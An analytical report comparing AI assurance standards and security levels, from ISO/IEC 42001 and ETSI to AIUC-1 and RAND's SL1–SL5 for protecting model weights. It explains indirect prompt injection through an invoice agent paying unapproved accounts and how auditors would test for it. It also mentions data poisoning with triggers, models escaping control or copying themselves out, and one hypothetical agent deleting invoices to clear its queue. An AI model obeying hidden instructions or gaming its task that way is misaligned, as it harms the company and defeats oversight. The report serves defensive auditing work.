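Standard-setters also need to hear about mistakes in their standards, and longer standards contain more of them. Stevens and colleagues found no established way to report a flaw in any of the three standards. They contacted the tax agency nine times in three months and received only automatic replies. The card council was more receptive and changed its rule on which parts of a network the standard covers. FedRAMP plans to revise its rules every year, which should let it correct mistakes sooner but will also give assessors new text to interpret.

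Many organisations fill the gaps with their own security measures. In a later survey of 40 security professionals, Stevens and colleagues found that 37 worked for organisations that had done so, and only 10 thought compliance was enough even for baseline security. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, so the group may be unusually conscientious. Respondents were mostly pleased with the extra measures, but they also described some that were badly managed and products that did not work with their existing systems. The researchers therefore want standards to include guidance on managing and auditing these additions, which assessors working through a checklist would otherwise have no reason to examine.

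## What an auditor can test in published AI standards

The best-known AI standards resemble ISO/IEC 27001 more than the payment card standard. Most require a company to identify and manage its risks, but leave the company or the assessor to decide how much risk management is enough. An auditor can use them to certify that a company manages AI carefully, or that it has taken certain security measures. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, is unusual because it requires testers to attack the system before it can be certified.

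### A test for hidden instructions

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as reading a company's invoices and paying them. A well-known weakness of agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent instructions that its owner would not want it to follow. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives the instructions to the system as input, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker embeds them in material that the system later reads, such as a web page or an invoice.

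To test whether an invoice agent resists indirect prompt injection, an auditor would need a copy of the agent with the same tools and permissions it has in real use. The auditor would give it ordinary invoices, some with hidden test instructions, and count how often it did something forbidden, such as paying an unapproved account. The auditor should also count how many clean invoices it handled correctly, because an agent that rejected every invoice would also avoid paying unapproved accounts.

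Two auditors could still run this test very differently. A standard would have to specify which actions count as a failure, how skilled the testers must be, and whether they may adapt their attacks after learning how the agent defends itself. It would also have to specify how many attempts to make, how many may succeed, and which changes to the agent require a new test.

If the agent resists all of 1,000 test attacks, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails against fewer than about 0.3% of similar attacks, by the same formula that auditors use for sample sizes. But an attacker can also try 1,000 times. Against an agent with a failure rate of 0.3%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A pass mark suitable for typing errors is therefore much too lenient for attacks, because an attacker can keep sending invoices until one works.

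An average failure rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers use 30 attack techniques 100 times each, and the agent falls for one technique every time but resists all the others. It fails only 3.3% of the tests, so it would pass a standard that allowed 5%, even though anyone who knew that technique could control it. The pass mark should apply to each technique separately.

### Certifying how a company manages AI

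ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. It contains requirements rather than advice, and works much like ISO/IEC 27001, but has 38 reference controls of its own. The organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. One control requires it to define and document how it checks its AI systems, and to specify the criteria for those checks.

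An auditor assessing the invoice agent would check whether the company's risk assessment covered prompt injection, and whether the company had planned a test, run it and kept the results. If the company had decided that resisting 90% of attacks was enough and its agent resisted 92%, the auditor could find, without attacking the agent, that the company had followed its plan and met its target.

If the company had never considered prompt injection, a good auditor would probably object that its risk assessment was inadequate, but would have to argue this from a general requirement because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention the attack. A less knowledgeable auditor might not notice the omission.

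ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is meant to keep out less knowledgeable auditors by setting requirements for their competence in AI. Certification bodies have begun to obtain accreditation to certify organizations' AI governance. The advisory firm Aprio received its accreditation in July 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). But accreditation does not give Aprio a threshold for how well an AI system must resist prompt injection to pass.

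The certificate covers only the organisation's management system, and only the part of the organisation in scope. A buyer who sees it advertised beside an AI product could easily mistake it for a test of the product. The British standards body BSI assesses products separately, and in October 2026 it launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). Buyers need both kinds of assessment, because good management doesn't guarantee a good product, and a company whose product is good today may lack the procedures to keep it that way.

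### NIST's advice on AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, January 2023) is voluntary. It lists outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that an organisation evaluates and documents its AI system's security and resilience. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework. A private firm can give an opinion on whether a company follows it, but has to invent the criteria. The framework may change, because the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a revision.

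A companion document on generative AI, published in July 2024, is more specific. It suggests red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, and names prompt injection among the attacks to try. This is good advice for a company looking for its own weaknesses, but it gives an auditor little basis for passing or failing a system, because NIST doesn't specify how many attempts to make or what failure rate is acceptable, and a company is free to ignore the suggestion.

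NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The preliminary draft of December 2025 covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It also ranks outcomes by priority, which could help a company decide whether to protect its AI agent's permissions before it improves its staff training. The ranking would be less useful to an auditor, because a priority level doesn't provide a way to test whether a company has achieved an outcome.

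NIST's planned control overlays look more useful to auditors. An overlay selects controls from NIST's main security catalogue and adapts them to a particular situation. A NIST concept paper from August 2025 proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. SP 800-53A already contains procedures for assessing the catalogue's controls, so assessors would not have to write all their procedures from scratch.

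An overlay could adapt the control on least privilege so that the invoice agent may prepare payments but not approve them. An assessor could then examine the agent's permissions, interview the person who grants them, and test whether the agent can approve a payment anyway. The restriction would limit what an attacker gains when the agent obeys hidden instructions, although the assessment would not measure how often that happens. NIST's catalogue also has many blanks for organisations to fill in, so the overlays will be much more consistent if NIST fills in the important ones.

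### Security requirements without a pass mark

ETSI, a European standards body, goes further than NIST by setting requirements for AI security. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) has 13 principles that range from staff training and design to the disposal of old models. Each principle contains short provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Most provisions also name who is responsible, such as the model's developer or the operator that deploys it.

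Some provisions are easy to test. Developers must publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and an assessor can find out in minutes whether they have. When developers share parts of a model, they must release cryptographic hashes, short codes that let recipients check that nobody has altered a file. An assessor can calculate the code from the file and see whether it matches the one the developer released.

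Other provisions leave most of the judgment to the assessor. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place if their model weights could be confidential. Assessors A and B would disagree about that phrase for the same reasons they disagreed about "appropriate controls". Operators must apply controls to the risks they identify, but may consider the cost and their own tolerance for risk, so a company that tolerates more risk can justify doing less.

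ETSI (2026) announced the standard in January as a response to risks that include indirect prompt injection, but the term appears only in the standard's introduction, not in its provisions. The closest provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack covers specially crafted inputs that cause unintended outcomes, which seems broad enough to include hidden instructions.

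Taken literally, "withstand" means that an agent fails if even one attack in a million succeeds, and probably no current agent could pass. Assessors therefore have to choose a more forgiving threshold, and they may choose different ones.

ETSI requires developers to test every system as part of a security assessment before releasing it, and operators to test before deployment. But it only recommends using independent testers and running new security tests after a major update. If a company's own staff tried ten simple attacks before launch and found nothing, the company could argue that it had tested the agent.

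An assessor may learn more from provisions that don't directly address prompt injection. Operators must log what the system and its users do, and the system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. For example, the assessor could check whether the invoice agent can also change suppliers' bank details. Interpreting "needs" still takes some judgement, but much less than interpreting "withstand".

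The ETSI standard refers assessors to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. The companion was still in development in January 2026, the month after ETSI published the standard, according to a summary on Wired-Gov. ETSI lists the companion among references that are not required for conformance, so a company could meet the standard without an assessor following that guidance.

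In the same month, ETSI published TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuous assessment. ETSI (2026) argues that one-time audits are no longer enough for AI systems. An automated test could attack the invoice agent after every update. But someone must still choose the attacks and the pass mark, because testing more often does not by itself make the verdict more certain.

The draft prEN 18282 covers more of what an assessor needs. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated it for comment in May 2026. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, but the draft is not yet a European Standard and may change. It is written for systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, but developers of other systems can use it too. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure adequately achieves its goal.

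The draft's contents list includes sections on designing and running adversarial tests, on what testers should assume an attacker knows, and on the events in a system's life that trigger testing. It also includes a section on acceptance criteria, which ETSI's standard lacks. The acceptance criteria section shares a single page with the section on red-teaming and the start of the documentation rules, so it is unlikely to set a separate limit for each type of attack and system.

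CEN-CENELEC also let a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if the provider justifies the substitution in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is sensible because defences against prompt injection change fast. But the assessor then has to judge the written justification, and may favour a company that writes persuasively over one with a secure agent.

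The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, has produced the longest list of controls. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, a questionnaire with 320 questions, and auditing guidelines, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). A list this long makes a company less likely to forget a whole area, but its length doesn't make any one control testable.

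The independent assessment control in Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) requires companies to commission independent assessments "according to relevant standards at least annually". The frequency is clear, but the test methods are left to the company. Under the accompanying guidance, companies should use qualified assessors and develop test methods, "including adversarial testing where applicable". Prompt injection is obviously applicable to the invoice agent, but someone still has to decide that and design the test.

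Under ISO/IEC 42001, which the guidance also names as a relevant standard, companies are supposed to set their own pass marks. The CSA's guidance on fixing faults suggests that companies track how often their models succeed in security tests, but doesn't give a rate they should reach.

Companies can show that they meet the matrix through the CSA's STAR for AI programme, which Tripwire describes as a route to independent certification or attestation. But the programme's first level is a self-assessment, so a buyer should check which level a company has reached before treating its entry in the STAR registry as a third-party assessment.

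### Testing the agent itself

AIUC-1 comes much closer to the test that the invoice agent needs. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, and covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. According to the audit firm Schellman, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and testing continues every quarter. Sensiba, another audit firm, says an auditor also reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Both firms sell AIUC-1 audits, so they have a reason to make the process sound thorough.

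AIUC conducts the technical evaluation, including the attacks on the agent, and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects evidence and writes a report. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent resists prompt injection therefore relies mainly on AIUC's results. This could make verdicts more consistent than if every audit firm designed its own attacks, but any technique that AIUC overlooks will be missing from every assessment.

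Sensiba writes that an agent must "undergo" thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. An agent can undergo an attack without resisting it, so a buyer should find out how many attacks succeeded, which techniques those attacks used and what the agent did as a result. An agent that reveals its own instructions to an attacker has failed less seriously than one that pays a false invoice.

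AIUC also holds more roles than an assessor ideally should. It writes the standard, accredits the audit firms, runs the tests and issues the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a process of about four to eight weeks in which AIUC's team looks for gaps and then helps the company close them. Desai (2026), the CEO of Schellman, wrote in a Fortune commentary that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. She was writing about AI auditing in general, and her firm works with AIUC, but her warning applies to AIUC too.

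AIUC has a financial reason to test properly when it also insures the agents it certifies, because it may have to pay for the damage if it certifies a weak one. Most assessors have no comparable stake. AIUC doesn't have this incentive when a customer buys only the certificate, and an insurer cares mainly about losses its policies cover, which may not include harm to strangers.

Companies with AIUC-1 certificates include Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable, according to KPMG, which has had its own agent certified. These companies mostly build products on top of general-purpose models. The certificate covers the agent that AIUC tested, and the company has considerable freedom to choose that agent because the standard does not define "AI agent". The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that companies with several agents start with the riskiest, but a company that wanted an easy certificate could start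 with the least risky.

In October 2026, the AICPA, which publishes the SOC 2 criteria, and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The two assessments complement each other because each provides evidence that the other doesn't. Over six months, a SOC 2 auditor could check whether a manager had approved each change to the invoice agent's permissions. AIUC's testers could show what happens when someone uses a hidden instruction to try to misuse those permissions. But the company chooses both the controls that the SOC 2 auditor tests and the agent it submits for AIUC-1, so a buyer should check that both reports cover the same system.

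Quarterly retesting is far better than a certificate that lasts three years, but it is still slow for software. If a company updates its agent every week, a quarterly test covers one version in 13, and the company could weaken a safeguard the day after the testers leave. The standard should also require a new test after any major change to the agent.

AIUC updates its standard every quarter. This lets it add tests for new attacks quickly, but two agents certified in different quarters may have faced different tests. A certificate should therefore state the version of the standard and the date of the last test. Otherwise, an agent that passed an easier version could look as secure as one that passed a harder version.

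### The standards side by side

| Document | Version or status | Requirements or advice | Who may assess | What a certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | First edition, December 2023 | Requirements | Certification bodies, preferably accredited | How an organisation manages AI |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | First edition, July 2025 | Requirements | Accreditation bodies | It supports the accreditation of certifiers |
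| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, January 2023 | Advice | Anyone | NIST issues none |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Advice | Anyone | NIST issues none |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper, August 2025 | Adapted security controls | Depends on who adopts them | Depends on who adopts them |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Version 2.1.1, December 2025 | Both | Not specified | Security measures for an AI system |
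| prEN 18282 | Draft for comment, May 2026 | Draft requirements | Depends on the law that uses it | None until publication |
| AI Controls Matrix | Version 1.1, June 2026 | Control objectives with guidance | The company itself or an outside assessor, depending on the level | Controls for AI in the cloud |
| AIUC-1 | New version every quarter | Requirements | AIUC and audit firms it accredits | One or more AI agents |

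For prompt injection, the documents differ most in whether anyone has to attack the agent and who decides what counts as a pass.

| Document | What an assessor must do about prompt injection | Test steps | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Check how the company assessed and treated its risks | The company chooses | The company chooses |
| NIST framework and generative AI companion | Nothing, though the companion suggests red-teaming | None | None |
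| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Nothing, because the outcomes are voluntary | None | None |
| NIST control overlays | Assess the adapted controls | NIST has procedures for the underlying controls | Depends on the values in the overlay |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Decide whether the system can "withstand" attacks and whether someone has tested it | In a separate companion document | None |
| prEN 18282 | Assess the provider's measures and tests | The draft has sections on test design | The draft has a short section on acceptance criteria |
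| AI Controls Matrix | Assess the company yearly, with adversarial tests "where applicable" | In separate auditing guidelines | None in the controls on auditing |
| AIUC-1 | Review the agent's code, settings and logs while AIUC attacks it | AIUC chooses | AIUC chooses |

(ISO/IEC 42006 is not in the second table because it applies to certification bodies and not to AI systems.)

An assessor who is free to choose could combine several of these standards. They could use ETSI's provisions on permissions and logs to find out how much damage a successful attack could do, AIUC-1's tests to find out how easily an attack succeeds, and ISO/IEC 42001 to help judge whether the company is likely to keep testing. The assessor would still have to agree on an acceptable failure rate with the people who will rely on the verdict, preferably before the first test.

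### Where frontier risks are missing

None of these documents gives an auditor a basis for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. An auditor would need tests of whether the model could carry out a major cyberattack, escape its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon, and a limit on these capabilities beyond which the model must have stronger safeguards.

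ISO/IEC 42001 lets a developer include such risks in its own assessment, but does not specify how to measure them or how much risk is too much. A developer could therefore get a certificate for managing them under a policy that allows a great deal of danger. NIST's companion on generative AI lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk and suggests actions to reduce it, but it doesn't set a pass mark for those actions either.

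The ETSI standard's provisions cover cybersecurity and do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, although its references include an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore satisfy every provision with a model that tells users how to make a nerve agent. The provision on "proportionate protections" for model weights applies equally to a small company's chatbot and to a model that a foreign intelligence agency wants to steal. The SL5 standard is a more specialised attempt to protect the second kind of model.

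The European draft has a similar limit. CEN-CENELEC define cybersecurity for AI systems in terms of resilience against malicious third parties. This covers the invoice agent paying a criminal because of a hidden instruction, but if the agent deletes invoices without any attacker involved, because that is the easiest way to clear its queue, a cybersecurity assessor could reasonably treat the problem as outside their scope.

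AIUC-1 goes further by including safeguards against misuse for weapons of mass destruction in its societal impact requirements. These requirements apply to the agent that a company wants to certify, so an audit can show whether that agent refuses dangerous requests, but not what the underlying model could do if someone stole its weights or removed its safeguards.

The CSA plans to fill part of the gap with an annex on catastrophic AI risk. According to Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026), the last phase runs from July to December 2027 and should produce public registry entries, benchmarking and a report on controls for catastrophic risk. The plan the CSA described in April 2026 did not include the text of any controls. AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors a year before that phase ends, so the first auditors will have to find their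 criteria for catastrophic risk elsewhere.

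## Standards for protecting frontier models from theft and tampering

How well a company should protect its model weights depends on who might try to steal them. A good login system may stop an amateur, but an intelligence agency could bribe an employee or tamper with the hardware before delivery. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should withstand.

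RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. They interviewed 32 experts and, with experts' help, estimated how feasible each method was for each category on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it guards against. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest categories, so companies need defences against those only at SL4 and SL5.

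| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Several people must approve sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
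| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

An auditor cannot directly test whether a company would withstand an attack by a capable state. The strongest operations might involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and no audit firm can hire such a team. A lack of known breaches is also weak evidence of security, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

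The definitions are also vague about how reliably a system must stop attackers. At the first four levels a system can "likely" thwart them, and at SL5 someone could "plausibly" claim that it does, but RAND doesn't give a probability for either word.

An assessor has to check whether the company has the listed measures, then trust that they would stop the attacker. The experts largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. So even if an assessor confirms that a company has the SL4 measures, experts still dispute whether those measures would stop the attackers they are meant to stop. RAND sensibly describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

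### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level into requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort, published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June. Security engineers from frontier AI companies took part, and the acknowledgments include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, although being listed does not imply endorsement.

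The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST's main security catalogue, SP 800-53. It reproduces 43 controls from 10 families, fills in some of the details that NIST leaves to each organisation, and adds guidance. For example, NIST requires pairs of interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from following an employee inside, but lets the organisation choose where. The standard requires them at every entrance and exit of a "Red Zone", a shielded area where people may work with protected information.

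Under the standard, a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The model weights would be kept there in "weight enclaves", which run only code the company has tested and signed. This setup would be impractical for a public chatbot, but the standard is mainly meant for a company whose models do AI research internally.

Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. A company can't quickly add radio shielding to a finished data centre or vet hundreds of employees. Chip security features take even longer, because the manufacturer has to design them in before production starts. The standard requires AI chips that can deny the host computer access to their memory, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for this. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by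 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

RAND's report covers only the theft of weights, while the SL5 standard also covers tampering. An attacker might plant poisoned examples in training data so that the finished model misbehaves when it receives a certain signal. The standard therefore requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until they have screened it. Screening is worth doing, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a company could comply fully and still train on poisoned data.

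The SL5 standard is still missing a lot. A complete version would include most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. Later versions will map these from Impact Level 6, which the Pentagon uses for cloud services that hold secret information. Defences specifically against AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems will probably also come later. Ten of the 43 controls mainly refer the reader to another NIST guide, on supply chains.

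The standard also lets a company's own security chief or site security manager accredit its buildings, but it lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. This is not a third-party assessment, and an outside accreditor would be an obvious improvement.

### Two controls compared

The standard is uneven, as two of its controls show. One covers the encryption devices on network links between a company's sites, and the other limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave.

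| Part of the requirement | Encryption between sites | Limit on data leaving an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Every network connection between facilities | Outbound links from enclaves holding "covered models", which the company designates |
| Parameter | At least two devices in series, from different manufacturers, validated to Level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-3 | No number |
| Evidence | Not specified, but validation certificates exist | Not specified |
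| Test procedure | None beyond NIST's for the underlying control | The company must test for leaks, but no method or frequency is set |
| Decision rule | Implied: a missing or unvalidated device is a failure | None |

Two assessors would nearly always agree on whether the encryption devices meet the requirement, because they could trace each connection, identify both devices and look up their certificates. The requirement itself still has a gap, though it wouldn't make assessors disagree. The two manufacturers might use the same software library, and one flaw in it could defeat both devices.

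Assessors could easily disagree about whether a company's data limit is strict enough. The limit is meant to make theft too slow even if nobody notices it. The company must set it so that stealing the weights is infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but the standard doesn't say what is acceptable. Stealing a 2-terabyte model would take about 18 days at 10 megabits per second and about six months at 1 megabit per second. One assessor might accept 18 days because the company would probably detect the theft by then, while another might object that the limit is supposed to work when detection fails.

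A thief could also shrink the weights first. Storing each number less precisely can often cut a model to about a quarter of its size with little loss of ability, which would reduce six months to about six weeks. The standard doesn't say which size to use. Thiergart and colleagues list the specific limits as an open question, so a later version may settle this. A testable rule could look like this:

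> The company shall limit each enclave's outbound links in hardware, so that sending data equal to a quarter of the stored size of the smallest covered model in the enclave would take at least 12 months. The assessor shall measure the maximum speed of every outbound link and add the speeds together. The company fails if the total exceeds the limit.

For the 2-terabyte model, this allows about 127 kilobits per second, or roughly 2,600 words of plain text per second. That is plenty for a small research team but could seriously constrain thousands of AI agents working at once. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to that work. Twelve months may therefore be the wrong number, but publishing a number would at least give both sides a specific limit to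 debate.

Even with a good number, the company would still decide which models are capable enough to be covered, so it could comply by leaving its most capable model off the list. The standard needs a capability threshold that someone else sets.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, companies commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity", according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The word "adequate", like "appropriate", is open to interpretation.

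The Code requires the company to define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must include at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is close to RAND's SL3. The company decides which other attackers to expect. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the Code, explains that the "appropriate" security measures depend on this goal. A company that doesn't expect foreign intelligence services to attack can justify much weaker defences than one that does.

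An appendix to the Code is more specific, and an assessor could test several of its measures nearly as written. The company must keep a register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights, and must review who has access to the weights at least every six months. Encryption must provide at least 256-bit security, which an assessor can verify from the system's settings.

The Code still sets no limit on how long an account can stay idle, so a company could review its list on time and keep all 120 idle accounts. The Code also lets a company replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is reasonable for companies with unusual systems, but the assessor then has to judge whether the substitute is as good, and the Code provides no test for that.

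The Code is more useful than the SL5 standard for an assessment today, because companies can already meet its measures. It is also much less demanding. A company could satisfy the Code while keeping its model weights on a network connected to the internet, which SL5 forbids.

### What companies promise

Companies also make security commitments in their own safety frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described the controls it planned for models that could help people make dangerous weapons. Some would be fairly easy to check. For example, nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the weights, and each grant of access would require a hardware security key, a written justification and another employee's approval, so an assessor could compare the grants with the approvals. But Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding, and it did not specify how long "temporary" access could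 last or how often it would run "regular" searches for intruders.

In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the standard these controls were meant to meet, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, since such people are very hard to stop. But an assessor who tested the company against its own standard before and after the change could have reached different verdicts even if its security had stayed the same.

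The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", but says specifics may change. To check whether Anthropic has kept this promise, an auditor would need a list of the controls in force when Anthropic made it.

For the most dangerous capabilities, such as fully automated AI research, the policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, an earlier version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful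 rivals. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, says he does not expect market forces alone to solve the related problem of security spending. Both arguments favour a standard that binds every leading company, because no company would then lose ground by complying.

Other companies have used similar language. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security generally in line with RAND's levels, from SL2 for some dangerous capabilities up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The phrase "generally in line" allows a company to miss some of RAND's measures but doesn't specify how many. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed regular third-party audits among its security controls, but specified only "relevant standards" for the auditors to work from.

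No leading company appears to have published an outside assessment of its security against RAND's levels, the SL5 standard, the Code or its own framework. In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart gave her own estimate of where the companies stood and noted that this information was "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic plans to have outside experts review its Risk Reports, in which it argues that the risks of its models are acceptable. These experts could find flaws in its arguments about security, but they would not necessarily test whether the model weights are well protected.

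In its policy, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that their systems are safe and lets them choose the method. It acknowledges that one party's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, and they would need criteria to do so.

### The levels nearer to present practice

The most detailed standard covers Security Level 5 (SL5), which no company has reached. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice falls short of it. Writing the SL5 standard first makes sense for buildings and chips, which companies must order years ahead, but an auditor hired this year will mostly find companies below that level.

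RAND's lists are the main source for SL2 to SL4. Some entries point to standards that assessors already use. SL2 includes NIST's framework for secure software development, SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and SL4 includes FedRAMP's requirements for its most sensitive systems. An assessor could start with these standards and keep most of the existing test procedures.

The entries specific to AI are harder to use. SL3 requires software that lets staff work with the weights while reducing the risk that someone copies them, but it sets no minimum for that reduction. SL4 calls for "significant investment in advanced security systems", which a company could satisfy by spending heavily on products that don't work.

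Two newer projects help only a little. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out five parallel levels for protecting the techniques behind AI models. These techniques are harder to protect than weights because a thief can learn some of them from a conversation or a glance at a screen. The researchers think companies can probably start on the first three levels now but may need government help with the top two. They call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so it isn't meant to produce a pass or a fail.

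NIST is still developing its AI overlays, now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. In a January 2026 outline of the overlay for predictive AI, NIST assumes that an organisation already has the controls in its moderate baseline, and it asked for comments on that assumption (NIST, 2026). The moderate baseline is a sensible foundation for ordinary organisations, but a company that expects attacks from a foreign state would need much more.

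An SL3 standard would probably be the most useful one to write next. RAND's experts disagreed only about details at that level, which covers the criminals and insiders who threaten companies now. The method used for the SL5 standard, taking NIST's existing controls and specifying the details they leave blank, would suit SL3 well.

### Whether published controls help attackers

One objection to publishing detailed controls is that they tell attackers what to expect. Anthropic kept its 2024 list general partly to avoid compromising its defences. RAND accepts that companies have security information they cannot responsibly share, and its SL4 measures include designating which details of the system protecting model weights are sensitive.

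The objection is much stronger for a company's own arrangements than for a standard. A thief learns very little from a rule that access must end after 90 idle days, but would learn a great deal from a list of the accounts that have been idle for 80 days, which a standard doesn't contain. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is free to read, and Thiergart and colleagues call it the standard choice for high-security organisations. Their standard specifies how strongly the shielded cabinets around the most sensitive computers must block radio signals, but an attacker who knows the figure still has to get past the shielding.

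Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. Chip makers, builders and data centre operators need to know the requirements to meet them, and a state that can place a spy inside an AI company could probably get a copy from one of its suppliers. Secrecy would mainly keep the standard from customers and independent researchers, who might find its mistakes. RAND warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company.

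Some security details should stay private. If a company published the exact limit on how fast data can leave the enclaves holding its model weights, a thief could work out how long they would need to stay hidden to steal them. A standard can instead publish the formula for the limit and have the company show its actual figure only to the assessor. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights to catch intruders. A standard could require such decoys without revealing where they are, and the assessor would open one to check that it sets off an alarm.

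Common standards carry a risk that private ones don't, because an attacker who finds a weakness in the requirements can try to exploit it at every company that follows them. Companies can reduce this risk by adding measures of their own. The assessor's files are a more serious danger, because they would show which requirements each company had failed. A firm that audits several frontier developers would be an attractive target for the same states that target those developers, and would need nearly as much security as its clients.

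## Standards for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards

A standard for testing dangerous AI capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, has to publish its method and pass mark but keep many of the test tasks private. If a model trains on the tasks, its score will partly measure memory. Tests of safeguards, the training and filters that should stop a model from helping criminals, have the same problem, whereas security standards can be published with little harm. Existing documents cover method fairly well but barely cover pass marks.

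### Why testers get different results

Assessing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is harder than looking up whether an encryption device has a certificate, because the assessor has to choose tasks that represent the ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. These may test real attacking skill or mostly puzzle-solving. A biology test may also measure whether a model could help make a weapon, or only whether it knows general microbiology. Two assessors who choose different tasks could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

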